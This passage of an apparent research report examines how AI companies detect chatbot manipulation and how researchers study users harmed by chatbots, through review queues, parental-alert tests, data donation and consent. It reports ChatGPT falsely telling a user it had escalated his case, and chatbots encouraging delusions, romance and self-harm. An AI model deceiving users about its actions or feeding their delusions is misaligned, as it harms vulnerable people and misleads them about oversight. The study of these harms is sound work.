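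The stronger lesson may come from Brooks's attempts to report the assistant after he realised it had misled him. ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it cannot do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts, and they replied by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked them to pass the case to the safety or legal team, he got a general message about hallucination (an AI model's tendency to make things up) and a suggestion to give bad replies a thumbs-down. His third attempt was also unsuccessful.

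A company that has to read seven flagged conversations to find one true case of manipulation should take care not to lose a detailed report from someone who says they were manipulated. It should read such reports first.

### What follows a confirmed case

The company needs to change the assistant's behaviour, and the reviewer can pass the replies to the developers without naming the user. Deciding how to help the user is harder. Platformer found little agreement on how developers should respond when someone expresses delusions or thoughts of self-harm. A crisis hotline number is better than nothing but easy to ignore. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to connect people with mental health experts or make it easier to message an emergency contact.

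OpenAI already has a system for teenagers that can alert someone outside the company after a flag. Software scans for signs that a teenager may hurt themselves, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to warn a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's. The warning doesn't include a transcript.

CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested this system from 13 to 16 October 2026 for its report *Safety Not Found*. ChatGPT almost always failed to notify the parents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises CCDH's own release. Brinsa (2026) describes the method in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers created four accounts for simulated 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and linked each to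 a parent's account at least a day before testing. They asked every account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, each in a new conversation.

The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests. None of the parents received a warning about eating disorders.

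The system failed in two of four accounts, which proves that it can fail on explicit questions, but this result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Because the test used only one account per country, it also can't show whether location made the difference. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. It also objected that the researchers' method is not applied consistently across AI products, but that doesn't explain the missing warnings.

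Other tests had similar results. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts whose users explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in the whole assessment. OpenAI replied that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active, as 송 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*. This delay could explain some of the institute's results, but not the two inboxes that received no alerts in October, because those researchers had waited a day. In an earlier test by Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours late.

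Outsiders can observe only the end of this process, so when no warning arrives, they can't tell whether the software failed to flag the conversation, a reviewer dismissed it or the message got lost. An assistant gradually turning a user against her family is also much harder to recognise than a question about suicide from a 13-year-old.

### How reading improves the classifier

Each conversation that reviewers read gives the company a label it can use to train or adjust its classifier. If reviewers found that four in ten false flags came from fiction, teaching the classifier to recognise fiction would cut false flags from 10,000 a day to 6,000 and raise precision from 14% to 21%. The developers would have to check whether the classifier had also started to miss real cases, since some people describe their real fears as a story.

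A confirmed case can also help reviewers find others. Adler recommends *conceptual search*, which looks for conversations with a similar meaning instead of the same keywords. A reviewer who has confirmed one case of an assistant discouraging medication could use this search to find cases about other medicines, including some that the classifier missed.

Without a method like this, the labels come only from conversations that the classifier already flags. Training on those labels makes the classifier better at telling flagged conversations apart but not at detecting the tactics it misses, so its precision can improve while its recall stays the same.

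Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed one in 20 false flags, they would add 500 false cases a day to the 1,600 real ones. Even clinicians often disagreed about ChatGPT's replies, so a second reader would be worthwhile for uncertain cases.

### Distress, false alarms and the police

In the running example, each reviewer would read about 36 flagged conversations a day. Five of these would be real cases of manipulation, or about 1,100 over a working year. Sarah, a worker in the Pulitzer Center's account, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Shorter shifts and counselling might help, but shorter shifts require more staff, so more people would see the conversations.

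For users, a false alarm may mean only that a stranger has read a private conversation, but it is much worse if the reviewer tells someone else. OpenAI tries to limit this in its warnings to parents. A July 2026 update in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* extended the warnings to cover teenagers whose accounts OpenAI bans for violent activity. The update says the warnings are not meant to cover fiction, gaming, general anger or abstract questions.

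Police referral has the most serious consequences. *Ваш «личный» чат с ИИ может дойти до полиции* (Antipov, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman. According to investigators, she told Claude that she would carry out a shooting at a sheriff's office and later said that she had a new weapon. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and its staff read it and contacted the police. The sheriff said that she called the AI her "diary". As of early October, no court had ruled on her guilt, and Anthropic had not disclosed its criteria for sending flagged conversations to a reviewer and then to the police.

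There are strong reasons to report a credible threat. Before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI's staff flagged the suspect's use of ChatGPT and the company banned the account, according to a presentation from Better Internet for Kids (2026). A ban stops someone from using one product but doesn't protect the people they may attack.

But police contact can be dangerous for a user whose delusions an assistant has encouraged. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. He told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him, and its first replies appeared to encourage his anger. After an altercation, his father, not OpenAI, called the police, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a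 knife, and they shot and killed him.

In a large queue, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. If reviewers wrongly referred one in 1,000 of the running example's false flags to the police, they would report ten innocent people a day.

### Would people stop confiding?

Users might stop mentioning the things that make them vulnerable if they know that a stranger may read their conversations or that the police may hear of them. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens with chatbots. In the survey, a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. That finding and the Florida woman's "diary" suggest how much users might hold back, but neither shows that anyone has done so.

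If users do move to an assistant without human review, the move could distort the first company's figures. Suppose three in ten of the affected users switched, and the new assistant manipulated them in the same way. The first company's true number of cases would fall from 2,000 a day to 1,400, and the company would record an improvement even though those users were no safer.

A company could check whether sensitive conversations fell after a widely reported arrest, but users might have changed what they discussed for other reasons. In a better test, the company would show randomly chosen groups of users different wordings of the same accurate notice about human review, then compare how often each group raised sensitive subjects, using only totals for each group. The company would have to be ready to stop the test if one wording drove away people who needed help.

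### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The user's identity | Details that a reader needs |
| Partial excerpts | The rest of the conversation | Context and signs of gradual harm |
| Logged access | Users against snooping by staff | Time spent checking the logs |
| Notice to users | Their choice about what to disclose | Some disclosures |
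| Ban on using research findings for enforcement | Users who broke a minor rule | Some action against misuse |

Redaction is useful but unreliable. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the conversations were anonymised but that the company acknowledged some sensitive information might remain. More thorough redaction can remove context that reviewers need. If software deletes a user's job and location, a reviewer may be unable to judge whether the user's fear of being followed is reasonable.

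Logged access has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks because it hides no evidence from the reviewer. It works only if someone independent of the review team checks who opened which conversations and why.

A company can notify users before or after it reviews their conversations. A general notice beforehand lets people decide what to share, and it should be specific about who may read a conversation and when the company would contact the police. An individual notice afterwards could also help someone the assistant has misled, but it needs careful wording. If the man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him were told that a stranger had read his conversations, he might take it as proof that he was right.

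A ban on enforcement needs an exception, because a reviewer who finds a credible plan to kill someone has to be able to act. The company could limit the exception to imminent physical danger, publish the threshold and require a second person to approve each referral.

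## Studying people who agree to share more

A reviewer who reads a flagged conversation sees what the assistant wrote but rarely learns what the user did next. If the user agrees to join a study, researchers can link that person's conversations over months, ask what happened afterwards, and compare the record with interviews, questionnaires or medical notes. In the example of the man who suspects his neighbours, a researcher with his whole history could see the suspicion grow and ask him whether he ever confronted anyone.

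### Surveys and trials joined to usage records

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first was an observational study of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with the model. From late 2024, the researchers built a group of "power users" by adding anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day, and they drew a random group of its users for comparison. They received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey, 1,743 of them from power users, and linked the replies to accounts. Across the whole project, they ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the assistant's use of pet names.

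They also followed about 6,000 power users, whose conversations were mostly in English, for three months. For most classifiers, most of these people rarely or never triggered a flag. The top tenth triggered flags regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Most people's rates held steady or fell, but a few people's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives caused the increases.

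The second part was a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report in full. The team recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each used a new ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They then compared people's scores with the time they spent talking to the chatbot:

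| Measure | Scale | Average at first measurement | Coefficient for daily time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

*A positive coefficient means that heavier users had higher final scores, after adjustment for their first score, age, gender and assigned condition.*

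Among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, about 98 people, socialising fell while dependence and problematic use rose. But the researchers assigned only the voice and the topics, and didn't assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. Heavy use may have made people more dependent, or people who were becoming dependent may have used the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could have been seasonal.

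The trial is also weak evidence about manipulation. One piece of ruinous advice might not change any of the four scores. Because every account was new, ChatGPT also began without the history that could reveal which users were susceptible. *Tailored to you* (2026) tests the effect of this kind of history more directly. To see whether personalisation made people disclose more or accept wrong information, researchers gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions and others one that had their background information from the start.

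The safeguards differed between these studies. For the voice users, OpenAI used automated classifiers that produced only labels, and nobody read the conversations. For the trial, the researchers obtained ethics approval and explicit consent, because they believe people should opt in to experiments on their emotional wellbeing. *Tailored to you* explained its purpose to participants afterwards and promised to delete their data once the analysis was complete. Explaining the purpose matters when a study may have led someone to trust a chatbot too much.

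### Donated conversations

In *data donation*, people hand over records that already exist. The 19 chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from their relatives. The Stanford-led team found these donors between September 2025 and January 2026 through an online survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

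Because the team had whole conversations, it could study what followed a given message. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. The team also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

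*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the order of messages from 19 participants to estimate who influenced whom. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The largest influence was the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If that is right, a company might interrupt a spiral by limiting how much of an old conversation the model carries forward, even if the user's beliefs haven't changed.

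Interviews can provide information that is missing from the logs. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people who had been through such an episode. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support or grand joint projects. Some had lost sleep or money, damaged relationships, or tried to patent what they had "discovered" with the chatbot. The team that studied the 19 logs also reports that interviews with many of the same people were consistent with the logs.

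A small archive of transcripts can be useful long after the original harm. For *DelusionEval* (2026), researchers cut 18 users' transcripts into 677 test histories and had current models continue them. The models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals. A developer can repeat such a test on each new model without looking at any more users' conversations.

### What an assistant writes down about people

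Some assistants keep notes, or *memories*, about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. The users had obtained copies of their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and then donated them.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and may have missed requests phrased differently. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in big career decisions. Another model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human readers 74% of the time on the legal categories.

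The finding is relevant to the main objection to the 2024 manipulation experiment, that its notes made susceptible users too easy to find. Real assistants also keep notes about what people fear and want, so a model would not have to infer everything about a user from the latest message. A note about a fear is less explicit than one describing the user as gullible, though, and the study doesn't show that ChatGPT exploits such notes.

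The memories came from InVivoGPT, a larger collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026). It holds 138,000 conversations from 300 people, who had been active for nearly two years on average. The researchers explained the risks, left out the file with names and contact details, and promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end.

### Comparing harmed and unharmed users

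The 19 logs cannot show which of the chatbot's behaviours are warning signs, because the researchers kept only logs with evidence of delusions. Flattery was common in them, but it may be common in everyone's conversations. To find out, researchers need a comparison group:

1. They recruit people with a confirmed harm and establish when it began.
2. For each one, they find unharmed users of a similar age and health history who used the same model at the same time.
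3. They run the same classifiers on both groups' conversations from before the harm, and anyone who checks the labels doesn't know which group a person belongs to.
4. They test any sign that differs between the groups on new people, then build a classifier for it and run it on all traffic.

The third step, comparing the two groups, is fair only if researchers run the same classifier on both collections. In the harmed users' logs, 21% of the chatbot's messages misrepresented it as sentient. Among InVivoGPT's ordinary users, ChatGPT presented itself as humanlike in 47% of its messages. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the ordinary users had a worse chatbot, because its definition is much broader.

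Harmed users often have very long conversations. If an assistant's declarations of love keep people talking, matching harmed users with comparison users on total use would hide part of the effect. Researchers should match on use before the trouble started, which requires knowing when it started. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, and only 86 gave that date.

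The closest study to a finished comparison uses medical notes instead of chat logs. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients with psychosis that chatbot use had apparently worsened, and 17 with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. In the first group, 61% were in a first psychotic episode, the figure Dolan reported, compared with 18% in the second. The two groups didn't differ significantly in past hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. These results suggest that people at the start of an illness are especially vulnerable, although doctors may also ask more questions at a first episode.

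Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records to look for signs of an approaching crisis, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They do not yet know whether heavy chatbot use causes psychosis, worsens it or is merely a symptom. *You're Not Crazy* describes an earlier UCSF case that shows why this is hard to determine. A chatbot encouraged a woman's delusions, which resolved after treatment but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots heavily.

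Even a good warning sign can produce mostly false flags when a company counts it across all traffic. If none of InVivoGPT's 300 users showed a sign, up to 1% of similar unharmed users could still show it, by the rule of three. In a million users, that would be up to 10,000 false flags, compared with 100 harmed users if the harm affects 1 in 10,000.

### Why a volunteer panel misses rare harms

It might seem simpler to recruit a large panel of volunteers and wait to see who comes to harm. If 1 user in 10,000 is affected, the chance that a random panel of 5,000 contains nobody affected is

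(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 = 0.61, or 61%.

Other panel sizes give:

| People in the panel | Affected people expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (the size of InVivoGPT) | 0.03 | 97% |
| 981 (the size of the ChatGPT trial) | 0.1 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |

If the panel of 5,000 did contain one affected person, the estimated rate would be 1 in 5,000, twice the true rate, with a 95% range from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900. The panel would need about 620,000 members to have a 95% chance of including at least 50 affected people, enough to look for patterns among them.

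The rate of 1 in 10,000 is hypothetical but plausible. Bergson and colleagues' 28 cases amount to about 1 in 7,700 patients in mental health care. At that rate, even a panel of 5,000 such patients would have a 52% chance of including no cases.

Recruitment makes this harder. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate data, but only a third of those completed the process. At that rate, researchers would have to ask about 112,000 people to get 30,000 donors. If they paid each donor $7, as InVivoGPT did for a survey and conversations, they would spend $210,000 to study about three affected people. Recruiting people who already know they were harmed is far cheaper, but it can't show how common the harm is, because the researchers decide how many harmed people to include.

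### Who does not take part

Volunteers differ from other users. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, donated their logs. Compared with non-donors, they were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them and had lower wellbeing. The researchers used these differences to estimate each person's chance of donating and adjusted their results. They could adjust only for what they had measured, so the adjustment would not reveal whether a chatbot had told some users to keep their relationship secret.

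The people most clearly under an assistant's influence may not think anything is wrong. SPIRALS, the Stanford project behind the 19 logs, asks on its recruitment page, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" The man who believes his neighbours are spying on him would answer no, because he thinks the assistant was the only one who believed him.

The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed support this concern. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners or friends. Loss of insight (no longer recognising one's beliefs as a symptom) was 38 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports, and isolation was 54 points more common. All four reported suicides were in the second-hand reports. Relatives may also write mainly about the worst cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many people fail to report. Even so, a study that accepts only first-hand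 accounts will miss some of the most serious harm.

### Consent from someone in crisis

To consent, a person has to understand what they are giving away and feel free to refuse. Psychosis can impair that understanding, and an assistant's influence can make a person feel less free to refuse. In two of the 19 logs, users showed a need to share delusional discoveries with authorities such as scientific institutions. Someone in that state might welcome a study as an audience for their discovery. Another person might refuse to take part to protect a chatbot they believe is conscious.

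Researchers could wait until a person has recovered before asking for consent, have a clinician outside the study check that the person understands the request, and ask again some months later. They should also keep the assistant out of recruitment, since the person may find it hardest to refuse a request that comes from the assistant. But waiting for recovery excludes many people. Only eight of the 185 reports described a recovery, while 30 described ongoing symptoms.

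Relatives can sometimes help. They supplied some of the 19 logs, and one of the users had died. But a log may contain things the person deliberately hid from their family. Bergson and colleagues instead got an ethics board's permission to search existing medical notes without asking each patient, which let them include people who would never volunteer. Skipping individual consent is reasonable for a count drawn from notes, but much harder to justify for complete chat logs, which can contain years of private thoughts that no doctor ever saw.

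Privacy safeguards can also prevent researchers from helping people. The Human Line Project removed all identifying details before it passed on the reports, so Morrin and colleagues could not contact the 30 people who were still unwell. Researchers who follow people as events unfold should decide beforehand who can link a record back to a name, and tell participants when that would happen.

### Other people, withdrawal and theft

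Donors can consent only for themselves, but conversations about a marriage or a family include details about other people. Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, suspects that chatbots also build profiles of the people their users mention. He offers no evidence for this, but a donated log can serve as such a profile even if the company doesn't make one.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use memories, participants edited their memories before sharing them and did not upload full conversations. Before releasing data, the researchers replace names consistently, make identifying details more general and check each person's records together. This protects third parties better than deleting names alone, though a former partner might still recognise a quarrel. These protections also remove evidence. If the woman an assistant urged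 to cut off her family deleted everything about her mother, researchers would lose most of what they needed to see.

Withdrawal can be harder than a consent form suggests. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants who used a chatbot for two weeks could delete individual queries, or leave and have all their data deleted. But they received their $75 only if they finished, so someone who found the chatbot upsetting had a reason to stay. Paying for each completed week would reduce that pressure. OpenAI also processed the queries under its own policies, so the company might have kept its copy even after the researchers deleted theirs. A Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), gave some participants a dashboard for choosing which data to donate, for what purpose, where to store them and for how long. An expiry date protects people who later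 forget that they donated or are too unwell to withdraw.

A stolen archive of this kind would help a fraudster more than a list of easily manipulated users, because it would also show which words had worked on them. The Stanford team therefore does not release the full logs. It offers 725 edited excerpts under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026), which forbids recipients from identifying anyone, sharing the data, or linking it to other sources in ways that could expose someone. Recipients must also report leaks and destroy their copies if the agreement ends.

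An agreement can limit what researchers do with participants' chats, but it can't prevent theft, so it is safer to collect less. The Character.AI study processed chats on participants' own devices and sent no raw text to outside servers. A study of manipulation could do the same and collect only labels, but if someone later identified a new tactic, the researchers would have to ask every participant again before they could look for it.
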